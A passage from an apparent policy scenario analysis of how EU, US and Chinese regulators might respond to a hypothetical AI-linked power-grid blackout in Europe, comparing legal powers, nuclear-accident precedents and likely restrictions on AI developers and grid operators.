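The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

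After the blackout, the European Commission could send all four developers binding questions like those it sent after the attack on Hugging Face. If a panel of independent scientists raised an alarm, the Commission could also test a model itself. If a test gave serious grounds for concern about risks across the EU, the Commission could ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

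The Commission can use these powers on only one model at a time. It would need a reason to act against each uninvolved developer's model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. By contrast, the German government stopped the country's oldest reactors all at once in 2011, without finding a fault in any of them. A general ban on advanced models would need a new law. Even the EU's narrow ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent did not apply until nearly a year after the Grok scandal.

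National authorities could act faster through the grid companies, which they already supervise. They could tell those companies to disconnect all AI agents from their control systems, whoever had made the agents. All four developers would immediately lose that business but could keep selling everything else. This seems the most likely early restriction on uninvolved developers, because it addresses the danger directly and disrupts little of the rest of the economy.

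European governments would have good reason to restrict an American developer that caused a disaster, because voters would demand action and few of them would work for the developer. Governments would be more reluctant to restrict AI in general, since many European companies depend on American models and the restrictions would also hurt Europe's own developers.

A rule against American suppliers would avoid the second problem. Australia's ban of DeepSeek on government devices is a partial precedent, because it was based partly on concerns about the company's ties to China. The uninvolved American developer might lose public contracts because of its nationality, and the European developer might gain them.

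### What the United States could do

The US government has no general system for licensing AI models, so it can't suspend a developer's licence as a nuclear regulator can. But it has export controls, and it could send a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 to any American developer whose models it considered dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission could extend its investigation of AI companies to the use of their AI in power grids. Federal energy regulators could also require new reliability standards for the American grid, which would restrict how electricity companies used AI without limiting developers' other sales.

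After an AI disaster abroad, a government would act mainly because it feared the same accident at home. American nuclear regulators acted on that fear after Fukushima, when they ordered emergency equipment but left the plants running. The nearest equivalent would be a rule about AI in control rooms, which would affect both American developers equally.

The US government would have less reason to restrict AI broadly after a disaster in Europe, because the victims would be Europeans and the companies American. According to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, President Donald Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax" in September 2026 and argued that new rules would ruin American companies while China raced ahead. He had also moved to override state AI laws in December 2025, which would block restrictions at the state level too.

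The Los Angeles Times writer goes further, arguing that the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. The letter to Anthropic is evidence against this, but a brief order against one company is a weak threat to an industry that expects Washington to protect it from lasting rules.

Trout says the government might help the industry after a disaster. If officials regard AI as essential to the economy or national security, the government may offer favourable loans or contracts, or pay for the emergency response. The US government might also threaten trade measures if the EU restricted American companies that had done nothing wrong.

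### What China could do

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register their models with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. After the blackout, the regulator could delay new registrations or demand more tests. The state also owns the main grid companies and could tell them to stop using AI agents. American developers would lose almost nothing, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

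China paused reactor approvals for 19 months after Fukushima, which suggests that its response to an AI disaster abroad would also be short and controlled. The government could pause approvals of AI for power grids and let developers continue their other work. But 19 months is a long time in AI, and a government that believed it was racing the United States would have a strong reason to end a pause sooner.

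The disaster would also give China a commercial opening. Its officials could present the accident as a failure of American technology and offer Chinese models to foreign customers. European governments might refuse to use Chinese models in public services because they also distrust China. Private companies that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it on their own computers, unless European authorities found out and ordered them to stop.
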